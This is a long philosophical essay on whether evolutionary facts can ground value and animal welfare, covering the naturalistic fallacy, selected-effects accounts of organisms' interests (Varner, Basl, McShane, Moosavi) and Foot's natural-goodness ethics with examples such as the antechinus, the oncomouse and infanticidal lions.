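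**The moral nature of human beings.** In 1986 Robert J. Richards, a historian and philosopher of science, defended an argument from evolution to moral obligation that does not depend on progress. He argued that evolution has made human beings care about the good of their community, and that acting for that good is what we mean by acting morally, so human beings ought to do it. Richards compared this "ought" to the one in "lightning has struck, so thunder ought to follow", where a conclusion about what ought to happen follows from facts.

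But the "ought" about thunder is a prediction. If no thunder comes, our expectation was mistaken, but nothing has gone morally wrong. The other difficulty is deciding which evolved tendencies count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that a tendency to kill stepchildren is probably an adaptation in several species. If it were one in humans, nobody would say that stepfathers ought to act on it. Richards can exclude it because it isn't aimed at the community's good, but then he is choosing the right tendencies by his definition of "moral" rather than by their evolutionary history. His argument also applies only to beings with a moral sense, so it gives no direct reason to think that a rat should have its sugar.

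William Casebeer's *Natural Ethical Facts* (2003) treats moral facts as facts about functions. On this view, people live well when they function properly, and recent natural selection determines their functions. Casebeer answers Moore by appealing to W. V. Quine, who denied a sharp line between statements that are true because of what words mean and statements that are true because of how the world is. If Quine is right, Moore's test, which relies on meaning alone, cannot show that goodness and functioning are distinct.

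That may be a good answer to Moore, but we still need a reason to believe the identity. Casebeer could say that the overfed hen does not function properly as a whole, because she falls ill and has fewer chicks. This works because overfeeding harms both her fitness and her health. When selection favours a preference that reduces an animal's comfort or health, proper functioning and a good life seem to conflict. Some philosophers have replied that the ends selection favoured are already the organism's own interests, but that claim is itself a bridge premise and needs a separate defence. Philippa Foot and others derive the standard from how a species normally lives, without relying on what selection favoured.

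**Value as a relation.** Richards (2005), in *Evolutionary Naturalism and the Logical Structure of Valuation* (Richard A. Richards, a different philosopher), thinks Moore was wrong to treat goodness as a simple property of things. Moore compared good with yellow, but colour depends on who is looking and in what light. People with two kinds of colour receptor instead of the usual three see fewer colours, and many birds see ultraviolet. So a statement about colour should have the form "object w has colour x for subject y in context z".

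Biologists already treat fitness as relative to an organism and its surroundings. Feathers are good for penguins, as insulation in the cold, but would do nothing for a tapeworm in a gut. Richards proposes that value in general has the same structure, and that it rests on things mattering to a subject. This is a clear improvement for questions about animals, because it makes us say for whom, and in what conditions, sugar is good. But something can be good for an animal in one respect and not in another. Saccharin can be good for a rat as a pleasure and useless to it as food. The penguin example shows how something can be good for survival and reproduction, but not that survival and reproduction determine how well the penguin's life goes. If value depends on what matters to the subject, they often won't.

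Curry defends an updated version of Hume, in which values are the "proximate goals" of adaptations and moral values are the goals of adaptations for cooperation. A proximate goal is what an animal actually pursues. For the rat, the value would be the sweet taste rather than the sugar it once led to, so saccharin would do just as well.

Critics say that such a theory explains why people have moral values but cannot justify them. Curry replies by comparing moral values to sweetness. Suppose humans find sugary foods sweet because their ancestors needed energy. It would be senseless to object that this explanation leaves open whether the foods are *really* sweet, because there is no sweetness apart from how things taste. Curry thinks it is equally senseless to ask whether moral values are themselves morally justified, because justification has to end somewhere, and it ends with certain human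 passions.

Curry admits that the analogy assumes no standard of goodness exists independently of human psychology. Even on that assumption, morality differs from sweetness, because people don't argue about whether they ought to find sugar sweet, but they do ask whether they ought to favour their own relatives as strongly as they are inclined to. They may have only other feelings and values to appeal to, but they still criticise some of their evolved preferences and give them up. Curry partly allows for this by counting a passion as moral only if it promotes the common good, so on Curry's account too, a passion is not moral merely because it is an adaptation.

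### Ruse's refusal

Despite the title of the paper, Ruse accepts that Spencer and Wilson committed the fallacy and that nobody can derive "ought" from "is". But he thinks philosophers are wrong to assume that morality must have some other foundation. Natural selection gave humans a moral sense because it helped them cooperate. The sense works better if people believe that right and wrong are objective, so selection gave them that belief too. In Ruse's view, the belief is an illusion and moral claims have no ultimate justification.

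Ruse compares morality to baseball. After three outs a team's turn at bat is over, and no higher authority could show that it *really* is over. People could give up baseball, but he thinks they can't easily give up morality, because their feelings pull them back. So he remains confident about everyday moral rules while denying that they have foundations.

Whether an evolutionary origin discredits a moral belief is a separate dispute. Ruse takes evolution more seriously than most moral philosophers do, but his view does not support an argument from evolved preferences to value. If he is right, people who care about rats do so because of their own evolved and culturally shaped feelings, which is close to what Harms concluded.

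### When people make the charge too readily

Ruse once joked that a philosophy student only had to murmur the words "naturalistic fallacy" to get full marks and go on to the next question. Several writers have complained that the phrase now stops discussion. *The anti-naturalistic fallacy* (2006) argues that neither Moore's objection nor Hume's has any force against the scientific study of ethics. Some evolutionary psychologists use the phrase defensively. When critics worry about what follows from the claim that some ugly human behaviour evolved, these psychologists reply that only someone who commits the fallacy could think anything follows from it.

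The claim that a trait evolved does not by itself show whether the trait is right or wrong. But almost everyone already holds some values, and combined with those values, the claim can have practical consequences. If men's jealousy is an adaptation that certain situations provoke, people who want to reduce the violence it can cause have a reason to change those situations. Evolution has also produced sympathy and a sense of fairness, so evolutionary explanations do not all support selfishness.

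Curry recommends that people who hear the charge of "naturalistic fallacy" ask "Which one?" This is good advice, but Curry's reading of Moore is doubtful. Curry takes Moore to hold, like Hume, that goodness exists only in the mind, and concludes that Moore's fallacy does not threaten a theory like Hume's. Although Moore calls good an "object of thought", he also calls it a "unique property of things", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as holding that goodness is distinct from every property that science studies. Moore's objection would apply to Hume's theory if it defined "good" as whatever people approve of. The better defence against Moore is that "good" and a natural term could refer to the same property even if they differ in meaning, as "water" and "H₂O" refer to the same substance.

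### What evolutionary facts can still contribute

Moore listed three ways of using evolution in ethics that involve no fallacy. The first two are the claims that evolution has in fact been an improvement, and that the more evolved is usually better, so evolution can guide us to what is better. He thought both were of little help, because we would have to know what is good before we could tell whether either claim was true, and we would then hardly need the guide. The third, which he found more promising, is that evolution may help us learn what we can achieve and how.

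The third use also has limits. Richard Rorty, whom Ruse quotes, imagined biologists announcing that our brains could not adopt some proposed moral code. Rorty thought the sensible response would be to try the code anyway, in case our brains were more flexible than the biologists believed.

Evolutionary biology can also correct factual claims on which moral views depend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the belief that humans have a special dignity because God created them separately from the animals. Evolution removes that support, though there may be other reasons to think that humans have a higher moral status. Klenk explains that science can also show where a moral rule applies without establishing the rule. If we blame people for offensive language only when they could have avoided it, we may learn from neurology that we should not blame a man with Tourette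 syndrome. Similarly, someone who already thinks it wrong to keep animals hungry can learn from a broiler's breeding history that a ration sufficient for the bird's health may leave it hungry all day.

Moore's doubts about using evolution as a guide are less convincing for animals than for people. Animals can't tell us what is good for them, so we may have to rely on indirect evidence. Suppose we have some independent view of welfare, such as that it depends on enjoyment and suffering. If selection shaped an animal's feelings to guide its behaviour, and its ancestors needed to hide from predators, we have some reason to suspect that it suffers when it has nowhere to hide. Experimenters can then test whether it does.

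## The argument that selected ends are an organism's interests

Evidence that hens evolved to fear open ground bears on their welfare only if fear is bad for them. Some biologists and philosophers think evolution bears on welfare more directly, because what natural selection shaped an organism to do determines what is good for it. If they are right, knowing why rats evolved a taste for sweetness is enough to know that sugar is good for them, regardless of how they feel about it.

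### Bodies made to be used up

Barnard and Hurst (1996), in *Welfare by Design*, proposed a view of this kind as a reform of welfare science. They thought that welfare research had produced contradictory results because researchers made doubtful assumptions about suffering and the importance of individual well-being. In their view, scientists can interpret an animal's welfare only in terms of what natural selection designed it to do and how its circumstances affect that design.

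Barnard and Hurst say that organisms are "designed for self-expenditure" rather than to last as long as possible, and that the importance of survival varies with a species' way of life. An animal that breeds every year for decades has to look after its body, while one that breeds once can use its body up. Barnard and Hurst regard the usual ideas of stress and coping as anthropomorphic, because these ideas are based on how a long-lived species keeps itself in a steady state.

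The antechinus, a mouse-sized Australian marsupial, is a good test of the view. Males have one breeding season, which lasts a few weeks, and then they all die. Their stress hormones stay very high throughout, which helps them fuel long bouts of mating from their own tissues but also shuts down their immune systems. A vet who found the same signs in a dog would conclude that it was seriously ill. On Barnard and Hurst's view, the male antechinus is doing what selection designed him to do, so the signs alone don't show that his welfare is poor. If a keeper isolated another male before the season and he lived an extra year, he might be the worse off of the two on their view, because he couldn't do what he is designed to do.

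The point about hormones is good advice, because the same measurement can mean different things in different species. The verdict on the isolated male is harder to accept, since the other male dies with ulcers and infections. He may suffer from this decline even if it is part of his design. Barnard and Hurst think that states like suffering evolved to steer animals away from harmful conditions for which they have no specific adaptation, which might suggest that he suffers little. But what he feels after his last mating has no effect on how many descendants he leaves, so there is no selection pressure to reduce his suffering then, and the pain responses that protected his body when he was young may still work.

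Barnard and Hurst also doubt that anyone can measure suffering directly, because it is private and may take forms very unlike ours. They recommend studying an animal's decision rules, or how it sets priorities as its circumstances change. They think suffering is likely when circumstances disrupt the design that these rules serve, and that we should then give the animal the benefit of the doubt. This is a sensible method, but it treats design as evidence about suffering. If welfare were nothing more than fulfilling the design, disrupting the design would itself reduce welfare, and we would not need to give the animal the benefit of the doubt.

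### Interests without feelings

Philosophers have given fuller arguments for the claim, mostly with trees in mind. Biocentrists hold that every living thing counts morally for its own sake. Trees presumably feel nothing, so biocentrists have to explain how anything could be good or bad for a tree. Ordinary speech supports them, since people say that acid is bad for maples and that weed killer is bad for weeds.

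The argument usually begins by distinguishing taking an interest in something from having an interest in it. Holm (2012), in *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology*, retells an example from the philosopher Gary Varner. Jane reads that vitamin C is good for her and sets out to buy some. If brain damage later left her unable to think about vitamin C, she would stop taking an interest in it, but it would still be in her interest. A tree might likewise have interests without ever being aware of them. One could object that vitamin C is good for Jane only because she would feel ill without it, and a tree cannot feel ill.

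In 1998 Varner used the selected-effects theory of function to argue that an organism has a biological interest in anything that helps one of its parts perform its function. Leaves have the function of photosynthesis, so a tree has an interest in sunlight. By the same reasoning, a rat has a biological interest in sugar, because sugar helps its liking for sweetness perform its function. Varner thinks that conscious organisms also have interests that come from their informed desires, and that these can conflict with their biological interests. For example, Maude knows the risks of smoking but wants to smoke anyway. Varner offers no principle for deciding which of her interests should prevail.

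Nicholas Agar gave a different argument in 2001. As McShane explains in *Against etiological function accounts of interests* (2019), Agar accepts the teleosemantic view that selected functions give mental states their content, and holds that they can also give content to non-mental states that all living things have. He calls these states "biopreferences". A plant that bends towards the light might have a biopreference for light. Agar concludes that living things are valuable because they have states with content. That conclusion needs a separate defence, since teleosemantics alone doesn't show that anything is valuable.

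John Basl's version is the most carefully worked out. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, sets out his two definitions, which amount to this:

- Something is good for a nonsentient organism if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and bad for it if and only if it frustrates one.
- The organism has E as an end if and only if its ancestors underwent selection for E, acting on individual organisms.

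Basl refers to ends instead of functions so that his account doesn't depend on any one theory of function. He specifies selection among individuals to avoid the question of whether a whole organism has the ends of its parts. The definitions mention only nonsentient organisms, but *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* (Basl 2014) holds that sentient organisms also have interests of this kind, which Basl calls "teleo interests", alongside those that come from their minds.

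Basl claims three advantages for the account. An organism's history determines its interests, so they are not arbitrary. These interests don't reduce to the interests of people or of other organisms. And they are the organism's own because the ends are its own. Critics have mostly attacked the third claim.

### From functions to ends

Moosavi divides the argument into two steps. For the rat, they are:

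1. The rat's liking for sweetness has the function of getting it sugar, so the rat has getting sugar as an end.
2. The rat has getting sugar as an end, so getting sugar is good for it.

This version needs no theory of what the rat wants, because it goes from the function to the rat's good without mentioning desire.

Basl defends the first step by saying that past selection explains which effect a trait is there for, and that this effect is therefore the trait's end. Moosavi agrees that talk of functions involves purposes, but doubts that a causal history can supply them. The philosopher Mark Bedau imagined a stick that floats down a river, brushes against a rock, and gets pinned there by the backwash it creates. The stick stays there because it creates the backwash, but nobody thinks it is there in order to create the backwash.

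The stick is an easy case for the selected-effects theory, because it isn't a copy of earlier sticks that did the same. Bedau's other example is harder. The crystals that form clay can replicate, and he argues that populations of them can meet the conditions for natural selection. Suppose some crystals have a structure that makes them break more readily, and each fragment grows into a new crystal with the same structure. The brittle kind will become more common because it breaks. These crystals satisfy all three of Lewontin's principles, but it would be strange to say that a crystal has the end of breaking, or that a crystal that stays whole has failed.

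Basl's definition applies to organisms, so it gives crystals no ends. But if crystals lack ends only because they aren't organisms, selection is not enough to create an end, and we need to know what being an organism adds. Basl could also say that crystals have ends in a thin, technical sense. Moosavi allows that anyone may define the word that way, but then the second step lacks support, because we have no reason to think that a crystal benefits from breaking.

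### Who gains when an end is achieved

The second step sounds natural because we usually think of ends as belonging to people, who gain when they achieve them. Moosavi's examples show that the thing with the end and the thing that benefits can be different. My eyes have the end of seeing, but I am the one who benefits. An exercise routine has the purpose of making someone fitter, but the routine itself gains nothing. The heart is a less clear case, because the blood it pumps also nourishes it, but few people would say that a heart has interests.

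A related objection is that "good for" may mean less than Basl needs it to. Some philosophers argue that things that promote an organism's ends are good only relative to those ends, as sandpaper is good for smoothing wood. On this reading, "sugar is good for the rat" would mean only that sugar helps bring about something that selection favoured, which would imply nothing about how well the rat's life goes.

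McShane objects that selection concerns the past, while benefit and harm concern what happens to an organism now and later. A plant that evolved in a warm, moist climate might have leaf pores that keep it cool by releasing a great deal of water. If the climate turns cool and dry, the pores still have the function of releasing water, but doing so may now kill the plant. McShane calls the view that organisms should go on doing what worked for their ancestors "deeply conservative".

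Basl replies that a trait can have several ends, nested inside one another. The pores are for releasing a lot of water, but also for releasing an amount that suits the climate, and for helping the plant to survive and reproduce. The mayfly's attraction to polarised light likewise has the further end of getting her eggs into water, so Basl need not say that laying them on asphalt is good for her.

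McShane answers that even the broadest of these ends comes from past selection, so a useful new trait from a mutation could never be among a plant's interests. This objection seems weaker to me against Basl than against Varner. If survival is one of the plant's ends, then a new trait that helps it survive promotes that end.

McShane's argument about reproduction is much harder to answer. Suppose that a plant responds to drought by putting all its energy into seeds, and dies. It has increased its reproductive success, but we would naturally say that it sacrificed itself. An organism can sacrifice its own good for its offspring only if its good differs from its reproductive success. Natural selection favors survival only so far as it leads to reproduction. McShane thinks that, conversely, reproduction contributes to an individual's welfare only so far as it affects that individual's survival.

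The antechinus is in the same position as the plant. On Basl's account, survival and reproduction are both ends of the male, and the breeding season lets him reproduce but kills him. If we weigh the two ends by their contribution to fitness, the season is good for him. If we weigh them in some other way, we are relying on a view about his welfare that does not come from his selection history.

Holm avoids this conflict by defining interests without appeal to selection. On his account, a living thing is a system that maintains itself, and whatever helps it do so is in its interest. The breeding season is then clearly bad for the male antechinus. But flames and hurricanes also help to maintain the conditions they need, and Holm accepts that they may have interests too. McShane asks why the ability to maintain oneself should matter. People who depend on others to keep them alive can still be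 harmed, and many would say that this dependence makes their interests stronger.

### Corkscrews, computers and the problem of scope

People also select features for their effects. A chef's knife has a curved blade because its makers wanted it to rock back and forth, and a fine edge because they wanted it to cut. If a history of selection gives a tree an interest in sunlight, a similar history seems to give the knife an interest in staying sharp. People say that washing a knife by hand is good for it, but they usually mean that it keeps the knife working well. Philosophers call the implication that artifacts have interests the problem of scope, and many think it refutes the argument. Varner wrote that if his reasoning implied that can openers and cars have interests, we should abandon the biological part of his theory.

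Varner's solution was to say that only natural selection creates biological functions, so artefacts have no biological interests. Moosavi points out that Varner does not explain why the kind of selection should matter. Synthetic biology, which aims to build organisms from scratch, makes the restriction look harder to defend. Holm imagines Arto, an engineered organism that can sustain itself and reproduce but do nothing else. On Varner's account, tearing the membrane of a natural microbe with exactly the same structure would harm it, but tearing Arto's would not.

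Paul Taylor, an earlier biocentrist, argued that a machine's goals derive from ours, while an organism's goals are its own. Basl, partly in work with Ronald Sandler, distinguishes two senses in which a machine's goals could be derived. In the first, the machine exists only because people have a use for it. People also grow corn for their own use, yet a drought is bad for a field of corn even if the farmer has abandoned it. In the second, we can explain the machine's goals only by mentioning someone else's intentions. Parents' intentions may also shape their child's choice of career, yet a promotion still benefits the child. These examples show that something with derived goals can have interests, but they don't show that machines do, since they rely on corn and children, which many people already believe have interests.

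Basl accepts that machines have interests. Dunnington, reviewing Basl's 2019 book *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, describes the dilemma this creates for biocentrists. If they deny that nonsentient organisms have a welfare, their view fails. If they base that welfare on selection, corkscrews and computers have one too. Biocentrists assume that anything with a welfare counts morally for its own sake, so they would have to count corkscrews. Basl rejects that assumption. He holds that corkscrews and trees both have a welfare but that neither counts morally for its own sake.

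Basl gives two reasons for ignoring the teleo interests of machines. People usually want to use a machine for its intended purpose, so their interests rarely conflict with the machine's. When they do conflict, psychological interests take precedence. Someone who does not want children may choose to disable their reproductive organs, which frustrates a teleo interest but wrongs nobody. For readers who give reproduction special importance, Basl adds a case in which biologists want to grow a million trees and then destroy them to learn about the origins of plant life. Basl thinks this would be permissible if it had no other bad effects, even though it would frustrate an enormous number of teleo interests to satisfy human curiosity. He admits that someone who disagrees will accuse him of begging the question.

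Moosavi has a better objection. Basl asks in his 2019 book whether the last woman on Earth would do wrong by destroying the remaining artefacts before she dies. Most people would say no, but we would expect the same answer if artefacts had no interests at all. If Basl wants to say that artefacts have interests that never matter, he needs to explain why these interests, unlike others, carry no weight.

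Even if Basl can explain this, his position is of little use to someone arguing from evolution to duty. It supports the claim that sugar is good for the rat, but only in the way that winding is good for a clock, and no one has a duty to wind clocks for their own sake. The rat has a claim on us because it can enjoy and suffer. Basl's *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* makes the same point about a dog that, like Swampman, comes into existence by chance. Torturing it would be as bad for it as for an ordinary dog, even though it would have no teleo interests.

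### A mouse bred for tumours

Designers sometimes want the things they make to be harmed. McShane imagines a car with a button that blows it up, after a delay that lets the driver escape. The purpose of the button is to destroy the car. If purposes determine interests, then the explosion is good for the car, but being blown up is bad for a car if anything is. Defining a part's function as whatever effect led manufacturers to keep copying it doesn't solve the problem, because exploding cars might sell well, and then the button's function would still be to destroy the car.

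The oncomouse is a real animal with a similar history. In the 1980s, researchers at Harvard gave mice an oncogene, a gene that can trigger tumours, to make them more useful for studying cancer. WIPO's *Bioethics and Patent Law* (2006), an article from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes the dispute that followed in Europe, where the law forbids patents on inventions whose use would be contrary to morality. The European Patent Office applied a utilitarian test, which weighs the animals' suffering against the medical benefits and so treats the tumours as a harm to the mouse. The case ended only in 2004.

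Basl's account makes it hard to say without qualification that tumours are bad for a laboratory mouse bred to develop them. Researchers chose the gene these mice carry because it causes tumours, and laboratories breed the mice for the same reason. Tumours therefore explain why carriers of the gene leave descendants in a laboratory colony. Basl holds that artificial selection creates ends just as natural selection does, so developing tumours seems to be one of the mouse's ends, which would make whatever promotes its tumours good for it.

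Basl could answer that the mouse also inherited survival as an end from its wild ancestors, and that it has a psychological interest in avoiding pain. These could easily outweigh the tumours, which would then be bad for the mouse overall. But the tumours would still be good for it in one respect, and that is very hard to believe. A broiler hen that overeats at least gets the food she wants. A tumour gives the mouse nothing, and the only reason to call it good is that someone wanted the mouse to have it.

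Varner could exclude the tumours by refusing to count artificial selection. This gives the right answer about the mouse, but the same restriction leaves Arto without interests. It also doesn't exclude every trait that destroys its bearer, because natural selection can favour such traits too, including the hormonal surge that kills the male antechinus.

### Starting from what is good

Moosavi thinks that these arguments fail because they try to derive value from a history that contains none. Bedau and the philosopher Peter McLaughlin hold that a claim about function already involves value. To say that the heart is for pumping blood is partly to say that pumping leads to something good, such as the animal's survival. The stick's backwash has no function because it does nobody any good. Larry Wright has also come to accept a view of this kind. Moosavi uses it to rebuild the argument:

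1. Living organisms are goal-directed and functionally organised.
2. Wherever there is a function, something with a good of its own benefits when the function succeeds.
3. At least some functions of an organism's parts do not depend on benefits to anything outside it.
4. So the organism itself must be the one that benefits from those functions.
5. So every living organism has a good of its own.

On this account, functions don't create interests. They are a sign that something with interests is already there.

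This gives a more convincing answer to the problem of scope. A car carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air, but only carrying people is its function, because that is what people want from it. An identical object that came into existence in a world without people would have no function. A car's functions therefore benefit its user, and the car has no interests. A lion in a world without people would still have ends of its own. Moosavi's example of a mixed case is the Merino sheep, which people have bred for its wool. Producing wool for textiles is an end that depends on human purposes, but the sheep's legs and heart serve the sheep. Likewise, the oncomouse's tumours serve the researchers while its heart serves the mouse, so we no longer have to say that a tumour is good for the mouse in any respect.

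The argument depends on a value-based theory of function, which is disputed because many philosophers of biology want an account that makes no reference to value. Moosavi also considers the charge that the argument is circular because premise 2 already assumes that something benefits. The reply is that philosophers can defend the theory on grounds that have nothing to do with trees, and that the premise does not identify who benefits. This reply is fair, but a sceptic who thinks trees cannot benefit from anything could accept that functions require a beneficiary and conclude that the parts of trees have no functions in this sense.

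Another difficulty is that some functions may not serve the organism that has them. A honeybee's sting protects the hive, but a bee that stings a mammal usually dies, so the benefit goes to other bees. Premise 3 requires only that *some* of her functions serve her, so this doesn't undermine the conclusion about bees. But we would need to know what is good for the male antechinus to say which of his functions serve him and which serve only his young. Moosavi accepts that the argument cannot establish which things have interests or what those interests are.

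On Moosavi's account, we have to know that sugar benefits a rat before we can say, in the sense that matters, that its liking for sweetness is for getting sugar. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to learn about welfare from evolution. If Basl were right, a biologist could discover what is good for a rat by finding out what selection favoured in its ancestors.

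## Foot's natural goodness and the norms of a species

Philosophers can also look for an animal's good in how its species lives, without asking how its traits helped its ancestors. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot argued that a living thing is good or defective as a member of its species, and that human vices are defects of the same general sort as shallow roots in an oak. Michael Thompson worked out the logic of such judgements, and Rosalind Hursthouse used a similar idea to defend an ethics based on good character.

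Foot thought "good" behaves more like "large" than like "yellow", the word Moore compared it with. If an animal we took for a large mouse turns out to be a rat, we have to call it small. Similarly, a book may be bad as philosophy but good as a cure for insomnia. To judge whether something is good, we need to know what kind of thing we are judging it as, and for living things Foot took that kind to be the species.

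### How a wolf can be defective

Suppose that a wolf eats with its pack but never joins the hunt. Foot's reasoning about it goes like this:

1. Wolves hunt in packs.
2. This wolf does not hunt with its pack.
3. So this wolf is defective in that respect.

Thompson calls claims like the first one natural-historical judgements, and *The Representation of Life*, first published in 1995, finds them in field guides and nature documentaries. The narrator says that the female bobcat has two to four cubs in spring, while the film shows one bobcat with exactly three. If those cubs died, the film-maker could honestly use another family for the summer scenes, because the narration is about bobcats in general. The second claim is about one animal. The third follows by a rule that Thompson uses to define natural defect: if the S is F, and this S is not F, then this S is defective in that it is not F.

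Foot added that the feature has to play a part in the animal's life. A peacock's bright tail attracts mates, so a peacock with a dull one is defective, but she thought that the blue patch on a blue tit's head played no such part. In fact, the patch reflects ultraviolet light, and experiments in the late 1990s found that it affects the birds' choice of mates. So it can take research to find out which features matter. Levy (2009) notes that Foot does not fully explain how judgements of goodness and defect are derived.

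"Wolves hunt in packs" describes the species, and it can be true even if most wolves do not hunt that way. It is true that the mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, although most mayflies die before they breed. Eckert (2025) traces the idea to Elizabeth Anscombe, whose example was that human beings have 32 teeth, which could be true of the species even if most adults had lost a few.

The two kinds of claim also support different inferences. If the wolf hunts in packs and the wolf raises its young in a den, then the wolf does both. But if six wolves out of ten hunt in packs and six out of ten were raised in dens, then most wolves have each feature, but as few as two of the ten may have both. Thompson points out that we can keep joining true descriptions of a species until no individual fits the result, because nobody is perfect. An animal that differs from most others of its species is merely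 unusual, and what most of them do has little bearing on how it should be.

Foot's first claim describes the place of pack hunting in the lives of wolves now, not why they evolved to hunt together. Thompson likewise says that such judgements are "in no sense hypotheses about the past". He adds that if God had created some animal to cover a river bank with pink fur, this purpose would be equally irrelevant to how the animal lives.

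Thompson also argues that we could not recognise anything as alive without some idea of its form of life. Cell division is reproduction in a bacterium but part of growth in a condor, and the dividing cell alone does not settle which it is. He concludes that Swampman, the chance copy of a human being, has no arms, does not bleed and is not even alive, because he belongs to no form of life. This is harder to accept than the teleosemantic claim that Swampman has no beliefs. The example of cell division shows that we have to look beyond the cell, but the rest of the organism might be enough to settle whether the division is reproduction or growth.

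### What is good for an elk

*Foot's Grammar of Goodness* (Lott, 2018) explains how Foot moves from what makes a wolf good to what is good *for* a wolf. The good of a wolf is the life characteristic of wolves. A wolf is good as a wolf if it has the capacities that this life requires, and something is good for it if it helps it to live that way. Foot mentions a deer that runs faster than the rest and so falls into a hunter's trap. According to Lott, the trap harms the deer by stopping it from living as deer do, but its speed is still not a defect.

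Zoo wolves seem to be a counterexample, because they get healthy food without the danger of hunting. Lott replies that the food is good for them because it suits a wolf's digestion, but that they are still worse off for not hunting. The second claim will mainly persuade people who already accept the theory, since a wolf might not miss hunting.

Bull elk fight over females every autumn, and some are injured or killed, so a characteristic activity seems to be bad for them. Lott argues that fighting exercises an elk's capacities and is good for it, but that a wound is bad because it interferes with the rest of the elk's life.

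This answer doesn't work for the male antechinus, whose body breaks down after his only breeding season. The breakdown is as characteristic of his species as the mating, so we can't treat it as an interruption of his proper life. Hursthouse evaluates social animals by how well their features serve four ends: survival, the continuance of the species, characteristic freedom from pain and enjoyment, and the good functioning of the group. If we extend her list to the antechinus, his suffering counts against the breeding season. But describing how the species lives doesn't settle how to weigh his pain against his offspring.

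### Do species have a nature?

Some philosophers of biology doubt that there is a way of life shared by a whole species for Foot to describe. In 1986 David Hull argued that evolution can add or remove any inner property of a species without producing a new species, so there is no particular property that all human beings must have. Philip Kitcher applied the point to reason, which our descendants could lose and still be human. Biologists also do without the idea of a natural state from which individuals deviate. Seeds with the same genes may grow into tall plants in one soil and short ones in another, and biologists treat neither height as the natural one.

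In *Nothing in ethics makes sense except in the light of evolution?*, Odenbaugh (2017) thinks that Foot's view can survive this objection. He draws on Richard Boyd's view that a natural kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of shared causes. On this view, an individual can lack some of the properties and still belong to the kind, and the cluster can change over time.

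Variation that selection maintains is a harder problem. Andreou argued in 2006 that species often contain several adapted types, and that some human ones may be unattractive. For example, mothers may be adapted to nurture their children in some conditions and neglect them in others. Foot can describe each type separately, so that a yellow-throated side-blotched lizard without a territory is a normal yellow male, not a defective orange one. But someone could then say that there are two types of wolf, hunters and free riders, and that the wolf who never hunts is an excellent free rider. One could test this claim by asking whether selection has kept free riders in the population, but Foot has given up that test, and it is unclear what she would use instead.

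### Males that kill infants

Selection can also favour traits that severely harm other members of the species. In the 1970s the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy studied langur monkeys at Mount Abu in India, where males from outside sometimes take over a group and kill its infants. Hrdy proposed that the killing helps the males to reproduce, because a mother who stops nursing soon becomes fertile again. In 1999 Carola Borries and colleagues published DNA tests on wild langurs in Nepal. In 16 cases in which a male had attacked or killed an infant, he was never its father, and the killers usually fathered the mother's next infant.

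Lions do something similar. Anne Pusey and Craig Packer estimated that infanticide causes about 27% of first-year cub deaths in the Tanzanian populations they studied. A lioness usually doesn't mate again until her cubs are about a year and a half old, but she may do so within weeks of losing them. Males often hold a pride for only two or three years. If the cubs are six months old when new males arrive, waiting for the cubs to grow up would take about a year of that time.

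The evidence that this behaviour is an adaptation is good, and the behaviour plays a clear part in how male lions reproduce. So Foot's reasoning seems to apply:

1. When male lions take over a pride, they kill the young cubs.
2. This male spared them.
3. So this male is defective in that respect.

Foot could accept that a male lion who doesn't kill cubs is defective, because lions aren't moral agents and "defective" is not a moral criticism of them. Hursthouse might be able to avoid this conclusion, because killing cubs helps a male leave more descendants but does nothing obvious for the continuance of the species or the good of the pride. But she judges animals by whether they serve these ends in the ways characteristic of their species, and infanticide is one of those ways.

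### From wolves to people

Foot and Hursthouse want the same kind of reasoning to support human morality. In Peter Geach's often-quoted comparison, people need virtues as bees need stings. A bee may die from stinging and a person from being brave, but both still need these things to live as they do. Foot argues that parents who don't teach their children the skills they need to survive are defective, just as a lioness is if she doesn't teach her cubs to kill.

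The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains that in 1972 Foot compared morality with etiquette. A person who breaks the rules of etiquette is rude, but has reason to follow them only if they care about good manners, and she thought that a wicked person might likewise have no reason to be good. She changed her mind in *Natural Goodness*, where she treats practical reason, the ability to act for reasons, as a human faculty like sight. On this view, someone who sees no reason to be just has something wrong with their reasoning, whatever they want.

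Foot seems to assume that an accurate description of human life will favour justice and kindness. Critics call this the Pollyanna problem, after the relentlessly cheerful heroine of a children's novel. Moosavi's *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection* lists some of the research they cite against the assumption. One study suggests that people want to dominate others more than any kind of justice would allow, and models of cooperation suggest that hostility to outsiders is among the most effective ways of keeping free riders out.

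### Odenbaugh's dilemma

Odenbaugh turns the problem into a dilemma about where the norms of a species come from.

- If they come from selected effects, they have a basis in science. But selection may have favoured traits that we condemn, and the view then has to say that people without those traits are defective.
- If they come from somewhere else, the view can leave those traits out. But then no science identifies the norms, and Odenbaugh calls the result a new form of vitalism, the old doctrine that living things contain something beyond the reach of physical science.

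His example for the first option is the claim by Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer that rape is an adaptation of men who cannot otherwise find mates. Odenbaugh thinks they are wrong. They gave no evidence that the tendency is heritable in the way selection requires, their account cannot explain attacks on children, and the chance of conception is only about 2%. But if they had been right, the theory would have counted such men as malfunctioning if they did *not* rape, and we shouldn't need to wait for the data to reject that conclusion.

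Odenbaugh argues that a defender can't escape the dilemma by appealing to culture instead of genes, because groups pass on customs, and some customs help a group expand at the expense of others. He cites a simulation by Robert Boyd and colleagues of people who punish those who don't cooperate, even though punishing leaves the punisher worse off. It began with 128 groups, one of punishers and the rest of defectors, and ran for 2,000 periods. Punishment kept cooperation common in larger groups than could otherwise sustain it, because groups with fewer defectors tended to displace the others. Odenbaugh therefore takes displacing other groups to be part of what punishment is for.

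Odenbaugh's historical case is the Nuer of southern Sudan. They required a bride price of at least 22 cows, kept larger herds than their neighbours the Dinka, and often outnumbered the Dinka two to one in raids. Between about 1820 and 1860 they conquered much Dinka land and killed or absorbed its people. Odenbaugh says that if cultural selection sets the norms, the Nuer would have been malfunctioning had they left the Dinka alone.

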